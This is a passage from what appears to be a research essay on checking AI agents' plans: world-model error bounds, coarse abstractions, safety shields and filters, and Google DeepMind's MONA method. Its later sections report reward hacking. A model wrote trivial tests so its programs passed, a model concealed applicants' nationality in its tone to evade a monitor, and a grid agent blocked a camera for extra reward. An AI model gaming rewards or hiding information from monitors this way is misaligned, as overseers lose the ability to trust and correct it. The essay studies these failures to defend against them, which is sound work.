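Finally, someone has to check that the jumps are accurate. If a jump model were wrong more than 1 percent of the time, 300 independent test jumps would have at least a 95 percent chance of revealing a mistake. For six-week jumps, 300 tests take about 35 years on one server, or six weeks on 300 similar servers. The result applies only to the routines and starting states tested.

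### A bound for models built from routines

Lobel and Parr extend their overlap argument to options. They sort detailed states into groups. Each option can start from any state in one group and stops when the state is no longer in that group. For example, an option for the group "disk full" runs until the disk is no longer full.

Options can last for different lengths of time, and later rewards count for less. For each option and each state where it might end, Lobel and Parr therefore use one number that combines the probability of ending there with the delay. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, an option that always ends in the same state after ten steps gets 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Across an option's possible end states, these numbers don't add up to 1, and their total differs between options, which breaks the original proof. Lobel and Parr repair the proof by adding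 a dead-end state that earns no reward and brings each option's total to 1.

They then compare an ideal set of options with an approximate set, in which each of these numbers may be off by up to η. Suppose that there are N states, that an option earns at most 1, that the approximate options earn the correct rewards and that γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The total reward can then differ by at most:

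1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ + (N − 1)η)

The same algebra applies if the second set of numbers is a world model's prediction of what the options do. With γ = 0.99, 11 states and η = 0.001, the limit is 50 out of a possible 100. The older bound that Lobel and Parr improve on gives 110, more than the largest possible total.

The formula treats every option as if it might last only a single step, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of the 50-step jumps. Its limit also rises with the number of states, because small errors for each possible end state add up. With 101 states instead of 11, the limit rises from 50 to 91. A description with fewer states would help, provided it kept everything the predictions depend on.

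### Fewer facts about each state

Suppose a developer sorts servers into "audit possible" and "audit impossible". A server with one copy of its logs and a server with three both belong to the first group, but deleting a copy prevents an audit only on the server with one. If nine out of ten servers in the records have a spare copy, the model will learn that deletion prevents an audit 10 percent of the time. That average is correct, but the true chance for any particular server is 0 or 100 percent.

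The developer can fix this by splitting "audit possible" according to whether a spare copy exists. In general, a grouping is safe to use if all the states in a group have nearly the same chance of moving to each of the other groups after any given action. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a more abstract set of states can make a safety specification easier to write and verify, but may make the predictions less accurate.

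A crude abstraction can be good enough for its purpose. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. A simplified model with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The model had no certified error bound, so the evidence that it was good enough comes from how well the robot played.

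### Why coarse facts can outlast details

John Wentworth, who researches abstraction, gives a general reason to expect that a few facts will be enough to predict coarser outcomes. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes abstraction as summarizing the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. He argues that these summaries can usually be short, because science could hardly work otherwise.

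His argument from chaos uses an idealised, frictionless billiard table. Suppose the balls are 6 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres apart. A ball that sets off at slightly the wrong angle hits the next one off-centre, and the error in the second ball's direction is about ten times as large. An error of a millionth of a degree becomes one degree after six collisions, and soon nobody can predict where any ball will be. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of balls or the size of the table, so uncertainty about these doesn't grow. In a gas, where the balls are molecules, the same few quantities determine the temperature and pressure.

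Applied to consequence checks, the argument runs as follows:

1. In many systems, small uncertainties about details grow until nobody can predict those details.
2. A few quantities change slowly or not at all, and uncertainty about them doesn't grow.
3. So almost everything that anyone can still predict about the distant future depends on those quantities.
4. A check that predicts only those quantities therefore loses little.

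Weather and climate show that a coarse outcome can be predictable even when the detailed steps are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes the popular image of chaos, in which a butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina and causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. No forecaster could predict that tornado from measurements taken three weeks earlier. But anyone can predict that Texas will be warmer next July than next January, because the seasons depend on the tilt of the Earth, which small disturbances in the air don't affect.

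Wentworth's reasoning supports the first three steps. The fourth also requires the harm to depend on the quantities that last, which is true of only some harms.

A disease outbreak is a good case for coarse prediction. Suppose a plan would delay a vaccination campaign by ten weeks while new infections, now 1,000 a week, rise by 20 percent each week. By the end of the delay, there would be about 6,200 a week, or 9,300 if the growth rate were really 25 percent. The check can reliably predict that the delay would expose thousands more people to infection, even though it can't predict who will infect whom and its forecast may be off by half.

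Even here, the coarse forecast depends on there being many infected people. Suppose an outbreak starts with one infected person, and each person infects 1.5 others on average. Under a standard model in which infections occur independently, the outbreak dies out by itself 42 percent of the time. If it starts with 20 infected people, that chance is less than one in ten million. A single case can therefore lead to nothing or to an epidemic, depending on details such as whether that person takes a bus.

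Predicting coarser outcomes works much less well for a leaked password. Suppose an agent posts a log of ten million characters on a public forum to get help with a fault, and 12 of those characters are an administrator's password. Any ordinary summary of the post, such as its length, its topic or the number of customer records in it, would be practically the same without the password. Chaos doesn't wipe out this detail, because computers copy text exactly, and the password may still be there in a year. It makes no difference to nearly everyone who sees the log, but it matters to one attacker who has been looking for a way into the company.

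When an outcome depends on a single attacker, there are no others to average over, and one person's decisions may be impossible to predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, perhaps including some about human brains. Ammann accepts a similar limit. She considers guaranteed safe AI best suited to fields that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, and less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions when the law of large numbers doesn't average them out.

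A check could still catch the leak without predicting what the attacker will do if it tracked one coarse fact, whether a valid password is public. That fact is easy to predict and lasts until somebody changes the password. But a developer has to choose to track it, and the physics of chaos doesn't help with that choice. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024), a conversation with Wentworth, discusses whether the useful abstractions depend on a person's goals. They plainly do for the log, since its length matters to whoever stores it while the attacker cares about the 12 characters.

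### Including every real possibility

Guaranteed safe AI offers another way to use a coarse model safely. The model can be vague, as long as it allows everything that could happen. If every future it allows is safe, the real one must be safe too. Dalrymple and colleagues call this conservative over-approximation.

Ammann illustrates coarse prediction with a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction doesn't give the exact temperature, but it can still be true, and it is all a safety check needs if the danger starts at 60. In formal methods, such a model is called sound, because everything it implies is true, but incomplete, because some truths don't follow from it. For an abstraction to be sound, Dalrymple and colleagues require the coarse model's possible next states to cover everything the detailed system could do next.

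The price is that the set of possibilities usually grows. Suppose a server has a disk of 1,000 gigabytes, of which 400 are in use, and a plan counts as harmful if the disk fills up. From the records, an engineer works out that use can fall by at most 10 gigabytes a day or rise by at most 20. The range of possible use then widens every day:

| Day | Lowest possible use (GB) | Highest possible use (GB) |
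|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 300 | 600 |
| 20 | 200 | 800 |
| 30 | 100 | 1,000 |

If a plan leaves the disk as it is, the check can certify it for at most 29 days, even if use actually rises by only 2 gigabytes a day and the disk would last 300 days. It can certify a plan for six weeks only if less than 160 gigabytes are in use at the start. It can't certify any plan beyond 50 days, because even an empty disk might be full by then. In a system that amplifies differences, the range of possible outcomes would widen exponentially and the limit would come sooner.

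A standard response to this problem is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues published in 2000. When the check finds a path to harm in the coarse model, it tests whether the real system could follow that path. If so, the plan is unsafe. If not, the check adds just enough detail to the model to rule the path out, then runs again.

Here the path to harm is 30 days in a row on which use rises by 20 gigabytes. The engineer finds that only the weekly backup can add that much, and that use rises by at most 2 gigabytes on other days. Once the model tracks the day of the week, its upper limit on growth is 32 gigabytes a week, so the check can certify the plan for 18 weeks instead of 29 days. The model still ignores individual files.

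Refinement works well for computer hardware and software, where a program can test a suspicious path against the exact design. For a plan that involves people, somebody has to judge whether the path could happen. Adding detail also multiplies the number of states. Another 20 yes-or-no facts can split each state into about a million.

A more serious problem is that refinement only removes possibilities. If the engineer never considered that a colleague might upload 500 gigabytes of video, the model has no path that includes the upload, so there is no counterexample to investigate. The certificate for 18 weeks is then false, although every step of the proof is correct. The method depends on someone including every real possibility at the start, and refinement cannot show that they did.

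For agents built on language models, this remains a research goal. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their survey that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while leaving the agent useful. The most mature method, monitoring an agent as it runs, reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65 percent in one study, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

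### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that guarantees of this kind won't be available for the most important AI threats, at least in the near term. Mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. They proved that bugs wouldn't make the program fail, but not that the lander would reach the ground intact. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

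Dickson also reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann replies that weaker guarantees can still be useful, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1 percent. Dalrymple had already written in *A list of core AI safety problems* that nobody will have enough information to prove that an unlucky coincidence can't cause a catastrophe, and that the aim is a guaranteed limit on the probability. This answers the objection about zero risk but not the point about Mars, because a limit of 1 percent is also a statement about a model, and it holds in the world only if the model covers what can go wrong.

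The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a model would have to simulate a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need precise data about the body at the start. Scientists at Google had recently mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

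Ammann replies that this much precision is unnecessary. A virus must enter human cells to infect anyone. A model could therefore compare each protein the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, to predict whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus is harmless in this respect, and the model doesn't need to predict how often a patient would cough. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

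This is a good example of over-approximation, and it shows that Dickson overstates how much a check must simulate. But it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann concedes that her full system, which would pair the test with a library of antibodies, is beyond present capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds goes further in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that proposals for verified safety in biology would require something like a thousand years of progress.

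Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, gives a more modest account in a comment on Ammann's reply. He says nobody was proposing to work out automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it can't make any others. A commenter on Dickson's article likewise accuses him of attacking a much more ambitious plan than the actual one. Omohundro's version looks far more achievable, but only because it leaves the board to judge the consequences of each sequence instead of requiring the proof to predict them.

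Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to find. Ammann reports that success on one benchmark of formal mathematics rose from 26 to 63 percent within a year, and AI has since become much better at mathematics. Dickson replies that the main difficulty is describing the world and stating what counts as harm, not finding proofs. Better theorem provers are therefore not evidence against this objection. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will also help experts with these tasks, for instance by suggesting surprising cases that a draft model gets wrong.

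The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can include every real possibility and still be precise enough to approve anything. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, calls the claim that it can "risible" in the same discussion. He adds that monitoring a system for surprises, as Ammann recommends, would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. That goes too far, since the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when one of them fails. But a developer who needs the monitor doesn't know that the model includes every real possibility. Another participant asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. A model that let people do anything would be sound, but it would block almost every plan that involves them.

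### Harms in the details that were left out

Every method in this section requires someone to know in advance which details are relevant to harm, and an agent that searches hard for good plans makes any omission more dangerous. Suppose the check tracks whether at least one readable copy of the logs exists. An agent short of space might compress the logs and move them to a temporary folder, which the operating system empties at the next restart. The coarse state is still "audit possible" when the plan ends. The plan also frees more space for less effort than a proper backup would, so an agent that tries enough alternatives is likely to find it.

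Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same danger in safety specifications. A simple stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching once a system optimises against it, which is known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system is good at planning. They also point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. In the RowHammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so many times that bits flip in the rows next to them, even though reading memory changes nothing in a model of what the software does.

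A developer can look for omissions by taking two detailed states with the same coarse description, simulating the same plan from both and comparing the results. If an audit remains possible in one case but not the other, the description is missing something. The comparison would expose the temporary folder, provided the detailed simulator includes restarts. But it can't expose a detail missing from both models, even though that detail still has effects when the agent's plan runs on the real server.

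## Short checks that end in a safe state and are repeated

A driver on an unlit road only needs to be able to stop within the stretch that the headlights show. If that holds at every moment, the car can travel 500 kilometres even though the driver never sees more than 70 metres ahead.

A consequence check can work in the same way. Before each step, it simulates that step followed by a backup course that leads to a safe end state, one from which some known course of action stays safe indefinitely. If the simulation reaches that state without harm, the agent takes the step, and the check observes the result and starts again. Otherwise the agent has to follow the backup instead. This challenges premise 2 of the argument against long simulations, that a check must simulate as far ahead as the harm, because simulating a few steps is enough if they end in a safe state.

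### The induction

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and decides once a second whether to drive on. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Its sensors show 70 metres of clear road. Driving for one more second and then stopping would take 20 + 40 = 60 metres, so the check allows it.

A second later, the car has entered fog and its sensors detect no new road, so only 50 metres ahead are confirmed clear. Driving for another second and then stopping would take 60 metres, so that plan fails the check and the car brakes. It has the 40 metres it needs to stop because the previous check required that distance to still be clear at this point.

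The general argument is a proof by induction:

1. The agent starts in a safe end state, so it has a working backup.
2. Suppose it has a working backup at some later step. If the check finds that the agent would still have one after its proposed action, the agent takes that action.
3. If not, the agent takes the first step of the backup it already has, and the rest of that backup still works.
4. Either way, the agent has a working backup at the next step, and so at every step after that.

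In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) proves this for robots. One of his examples is a walking robot meant to run as fast as possible without falling. One backup policy brings it to a halt and another keeps it standing. The robot rarely has to halt completely, because the agent takes over again as soon as its next action passes the check.

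The check only has to simulate the agent's next action and then the backup, which can be much simpler than the agent. This avoids most of the extra error that Lambert and colleagues found when a controller chose its actions from predicted states.

### Where the argument needs an accurate model

Bastani assumes that the robot has known, deterministic dynamics and perceives obstacles accurately. The proof's predictions of the next state and the backup's path rely on these assumptions. The proof also relies on the end state being permanently safe, which no rollout tests.

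If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop instead of 40. Every earlier check may have passed, because the mistake shows only when the car has to brake hard. Cars seldom brake hard, so ordinary driving data may contain few examples of the manoeuvre the checks depend on.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, deal with model error in what they call a predictive safety filter. The filter searches for a plan that reaches the safe end state in N steps and changes the agent's action as little as possible, rather than testing one fixed backup policy. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one, with N − 1 steps left, then N − 2, until the system reaches the safe state.

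With a perfect model, that is the whole argument. With an imperfect one, the filter needs a bound on the one-step error that holds at every future step with a chosen probability. It then keeps its plans away from the limits by a margin that grows along the plan. After i steps, the margin as a share of each limit is:

m(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r)

This is the earlier bound on rollout error, with the first step's margin, m, in place of ε and r in place of L. Here r is the share of a deviation that remains after one step if a controller steers back towards the plan. A system that amplifies errors without a controller can have an r below 1 with one, which is an advantage over an uncorrected rollout.

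One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing itself upright with a weak motor, without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The safe end state was to hang within 30 degrees of the bottom, moving slowly. The backup in that state was to do nothing. With m = 0.02 and r about 0.995, the margin reaches 38 percent after the filter's 20 steps, so a plan has to end within 19 degrees of the bottom instead of 30. After 58 steps, the margin would exceed 100 percent and no plan could qualify.

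The pendulum learned to swing upright in eight attempts and never broke its limits, though it did break them without the filter. However, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margin using trial simulations, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can derive a sound margin for a complicated system.

An alternative is to work out in advance every state from which the system can stay safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation needed for the standard method grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A predictive filter needs only a small safe region, such as the area around a resting position, and extends it by planning. This makes the filter practical for large systems, but someone still has to supply the small region.

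### Learning to estimate later harm

When nobody can specify a safe end state, a developer can train a second model, called a safety critic, to estimate the harm that would occur after the rollout ends. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the need for one with a robot that looks only two squares ahead. The robot can avoid a vat of acid beside it, but it steps onto a conveyor belt because it can't see that the belt ends in another vat.

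A critic learns to estimate harm along the belt from the last square back to the first. When a simulated robot on the last square falls into the acid, the critic raises its estimate for that square. It next raises its estimate for the square before, which leads there, and after enough rollouts the estimate is also high at the start of the belt. A two-square rollout that ends on the belt now ends on a square with a high estimate of harm.

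Their system learns everything from experience, given only a label for each state showing whether it breaks a safety rule. Before each action, it draws 512 rollouts of 15 steps from a world model called DreamerV3. It adds the critic's estimate to the end of each rollout, which is meant to extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. The action goes through if at least 99 percent of the rollouts look safe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to minimise predicted harm chooses the action.

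Goodall and Belardinelli counted rule violations in five Atari games over 10 million training steps. They compared their method with DreamerV3 alone and with a version that penalised the agent for violations:

| Game | DreamerV3 alone | With penalties | With shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
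| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

Shielding reduced violations by 21 percent (Enduro) to 97 percent (Kung Fu Master), and the best scores were about the same or higher. But each figure comes from a single run, and in Enduro two older agents with no safety mechanism had fewer violations than the shielded one. The comparison also tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

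Thousands of violations are also far from what the induction guarantees, partly because the model, the critic and the backup policy all start out untrained. The look-ahead is also limited to 30 steps of four frames each, or 120 frames, while in Bowling a bad throw comes hundreds of frames before the miss.

### Why the error moves instead of disappearing

The critic's estimate is itself a long-range prediction. The rollout can stop after 15 steps because this estimate covers the later steps, so any error about those steps is now in the estimate.

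Errors can also build up in the critic, because it learns the value of each state partly from its own estimates for later states. Suppose harm counts 1 percent less for each step it is delayed, and each estimate adds an error of 0.002 in the same direction, on a scale where immediate harm counts as 1. These errors add up to 0.002/(1 − 0.99), or 0.2. The arithmetic is the same as for a rollout with L = 0.99, except that the error passes from later states to earlier ones.

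Goodall and Belardinelli train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, because overestimates would make the shield too cautious. This is sensible for an agent that has to explore a game, but it would make a check on irreversible actions more likely to miss dangerous ones.

The critic also learns from futures that the world model generates, so it can't learn about a harm that the model leaves out. The theoretical guarantee also depends on the world model's accuracy. It keeps the estimated chance of a violation within 30 steps accurate to within 9 percentage points if the world model misplaces no more than 0.3 percent of the probability at any step. The guarantee covers complete rollouts, and it extends past the 15th step only if the critic is accurate.

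*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) goes back to a backup controller and a safe region supplied by the developer. Only the dynamics are unknown, and the learned model gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. This restores the induction in a probabilistic form, because each check allows a small chance that the backup will fail, and these chances add up over the run. For a total risk of 1 percent over 1,000 steps, each check can allow a risk of only one in 100,000. For an unlimited run, the checks have to keep getting stricter.

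Many shields don't keep a running total of the risk an agent has taken. The one that Brorholt and colleagues built counts only the risk over the next few steps, so the total can grow well beyond the threshold.

### Safety filters inside a learned model

Much recent work on robots concerns latent safety filters, which operate on a world model's internal description of a scene. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced them for failures that are hard to write as equations. The world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers (544 in one experiment), and a classifier learns which lists represent a failure.

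The filter then learns, entirely from simulated futures, how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid failing. The critic in Goodall and Belardinelli's system instead estimates what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. The newer estimate is closer to the condition in the induction, because a good value means that some safe course still exists. But it is approximate, because an exact calculation over 544 numbers is infeasible.

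A later version, *AnySafe* (2025), lets a user change what counts as a failure while the robot is running by supplying an image of the failure. This makes the filter more flexible but doesn't make its simulated futures more accurate.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that when a robot entered an unfamiliar situation, its world model predicted that it would jump from the failure region straight to a safe state. A filter that learns from such predictions overestimates how safe the robot is and can miss even known failures. The paper proposes making the filter account for the world model's uncertainty.

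This doesn't help when a safe state and an unsafe one have the same internal description. The filter must then allow both or block both, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out. Developers can add safety labels when they train the world model, or train a separate encoder on safety labels alone, but both remedies need examples of the harm.

### How far to trust a rollout

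A check can stop a rollout or block the action once the prediction becomes too unreliable. To do this, it has to estimate the prediction error without knowing the true future.

One common method is to train an ensemble, perhaps five models with different random starting values, and compare their predictions. The models usually agree where training data are plentiful and often differ where data are scarce, and the differences tend to grow as the rollout goes on. A check can use these differences to identify where errors are likely, but not to measure how large they are, because five predictions that lie within 10 centimetres of one another might all be wrong by a metre.

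Conformal prediction measures prediction errors directly. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) applies it to complete rollouts. The developer keeps some recorded runs out of training, simulates each one and compares the predictions with what happened. Each run's score is its largest scaled error at any step.

Suppose the typical error is 1 centimetre after one step, 5 after ten and 20 after twenty, and the developer has measured the error in 99 runs. A run scores 2 if, at its worst step, the error was twice the typical error for that step. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th. If that score is 1.8, the band around a new prediction extends 1.8 centimetres to each side after one step, 9 after ten and 36 after twenty. The real path stays inside the band at every step with a probability of at least 95 percent. A plan passes if everything in the band is safe.

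This method works for any world model and needs as few as 19 runs for 95 percent confidence. With only 19, the band is as wide as the largest prediction error among them. Each run has to last as long as the horizon, so for a six-week horizon, 19 runs on one server take more than two years.

Another approach, used in *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), is to measure errors one step at a time and divide the permitted risk among the steps. A total risk of 5 percent over 20 steps leaves 0.25 percent for each, which takes at least 399 recorded steps to calibrate. Over 1,000 steps, the minimum is 19,999. With fewer recorded steps than the minimum, the method gives an infinitely wide band, which doesn't understate the error but forces the check to block everything.

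All these bands assume that the new situation resembles the recorded ones. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses the error bound to keep plans away from obstacles and requires the calibration examples to be independent draws from the same distribution. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans doesn't draw them at random, and it may pick one of the 5 percent for which the band fails.

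Ensembles have the same weakness, but it is more misleading. Five models trained on the same records can all give the same confident prediction about a situation those records don't cover, as happened with the slippery area in Cao and Bansal's test.

"Pixels to Proofs" adds a requirement that all predicted states stay within a region containing most of the calibration data. Cao and Bansal's filter widens its band after recent errors, but only up to a fixed maximum. Before it has measured any errors, the filter uses that maximum. If the maximum is too small, the filter can still miss a large error, and if it is too large, the robot becomes needlessly cautious. Both safeguards help on unfamiliar roads, but neither can detect a difference that the internal description leaves out.

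### What is a parked car for a software agent?

A parked car is a good end state because it can stay where it is without causing harm, and other people are unlikely to make it dangerous unless it is parked on a motorway. Robots don't always have such a state. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that stopping immediately can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, and concludes that no response is safe in every case.

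Software agents often have no equivalent safe state. For example, an agent might email a confidential price list to the wrong customer. Doing nothing is safe while the message is a draft, but once it is sent, the agent can't make the customer forget the prices. It can apologise and ask the customer to delete the email, but that backup works only if the customer cooperates.

Share trading has a safe end state, since an agent can sell what it has bought and hold cash, but the agent doesn't control the price at which it sells. Suppose it buys 10,000 shares at $50 and its backup is to sell if the price falls to $45, which is meant to limit the loss to $50,000. If bad news comes out overnight and trading resumes at $30, the loss is $200,000. The backup can fail here as braking can on an icy road, but in a market the failure may happen because many people are selling at once and pushing the price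 down.

Whether a company can return to a safe state after its code is published depends on what the code contained. If it contained a password, the agent can have the password changed. The published password then no longer works, and the company is back in a safe state provided that nobody used it in the meantime. If the code contained a trade secret, deleting the page doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

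I know of no published test of this scheme on agents that send emails, trade or publish code. It should work best when the agent acts only inside systems that can restore an earlier state, because the backup then depends mostly on software the developer can test. It is least suited to tasks whose important consequences depend on what other people know or decide.

### What rechecking can and cannot correct

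Repeated observation greatly reduces errors about the present state. For the vehicle with L = 1.1 and a one-step error of one centimetre, a single 100-step rollout could be off by more than a kilometre. If the check measures the true position every ten steps and starts a new rollout from there, the error never exceeds 16 centimetres. Observation also replaces guesses about other people with facts about what they have done so far.

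Repeating a check can't restore an option that has gone. A check run a minute after the email is sent may identify exactly who received it and give an accurate verdict, but the commitment point has passed. The induction therefore requires, before the agent acts, a working backup from the state that the next action leads to. A short check that only tests for harm within H steps can be repeated every second and still let the agent walk onto the conveyor belt.

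In the server example, much depends on the choice of end state. As before, deleted logs stay recoverable for three days. The developer defines a safe end state as one where the logs exist and the disk has room, and the backup course is to restore the logs to a second disk. The check can let the agent delete the logs because they can still be restored the next day. On day 3, the check predicts that the logs will be unrecoverable if it waits another day, so it restores them. It simulates only a day or so beyond each decision and predicts nothing about the bank or the auditor.

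If the developer instead defines the safe end state as a server with free space and every service running, the check will not flag day 3, because the server meets that definition even without its logs.

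## Limiting the plan when its consequences cannot be foreseen

An operator who can't tell which end states are safe can still change the plan. If the agent copies the logs to a second machine before it deletes anything, the company can answer the bank and the auditor, even though nobody predicted that either would ask. The copy also helps with events that no world model includes, such as a lawsuit next year.

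The general view behind this is that when a forecast becomes unreliable, restricting the plan is better than lengthening the forecast. In the earlier illustration, lengthening the rollout did little to reveal harms that took weeks to appear and added false alarms. A restriction can prevent a harm even if no one recognises that the plan is harmful.

The case for limiting the plan gets stronger as agents become more capable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Better oversight can expand that area, but AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move outside it that baffled top players. If an overseer can't tell whether an unfamiliar strategy is brilliant or harmful, the remaining option is to restrict the agent to strategies that human experts understand.

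### How MONA works

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is a training method from Google DeepMind that addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in ways its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward only when combined, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have caught.

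In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. A first step that earns little can still be worth taking if it makes a hack possible. With MONA, the agent learns to maximise only:

r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose long-term value the overseer recognises.

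Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for the share of tests it passes. Thorough tests earn 0.95 from the overseer, and the program passes 60 percent of them. Trivial tests earn 0.90, and the program passes them all. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.55 and 1.90, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA compares 0.95 with 0.90 at the first step, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. (The numbers are invented.)

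### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

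In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 cited a very low debt-to-income ratio, while its summary for an English teacher with the same figures warned of very little disposable income. The monitor rarely penalized the model. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

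The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the original contrast from DeepMind's released data, then ran a pilot in which a learned model supplied the approval:

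| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The pilot also used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once.

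For language models, the evidence still comes from two-step tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which studies a different remedy, leaves hacks that unfold over several turns to future work and expects them to be a bigger problem in longer tasks.

MONA loses some performance almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise total reward. An agent trained this way would have struggled to learn AlphaGo's surprising move, whose value people understood only later. But such an agent can do better than its overseer, since recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it.

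### What the overseer still has to foresee

The overseer has to predict whether a step will help with the rest of the task and rate an honest step above one that prepares a hack, but it doesn't have to recognise the hack. In Camera Dropbox, even very noisy approval could produce good behaviour without hacking, if the researchers let the agent plan a suitable number of steps ahead.

Filan objected that trivial tests are correct, so an overseer who checks only correctness has no reason to rate thorough ones higher. Lindner replied that the language model used as the overseer probably did rate thorough tests higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried an overseer that judged correctness alone, so the result may depend on those higher ratings.

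An overseer is more dangerous when they foresee a good outcome but not the bad way the agent will reach it. Suppose an AI proposes a new company structure, and the overseer correctly predicts high profits but doesn't notice that they will come from fraud. The overseer then approves the first step of the fraud. They would have had less reason to approve it if they had predicted neither the profits nor the fraud, and would have refused if they had predicted both. Lindner considers this partial foresight unlikely in a person who thinks a plan through, but he agrees that it could happen with a prediction market.

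A consequence check can have the same partial foresight if it reports a plan's outcome but not how it comes about. Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to this in the loan task. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality again. A perfect simulator of the agent's own future behaviour would create much the same incentives as ordinary training. An operator who trains an agent on simulated outcomes may therefore lose most of MONA's protection.

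### Archive first, delete later

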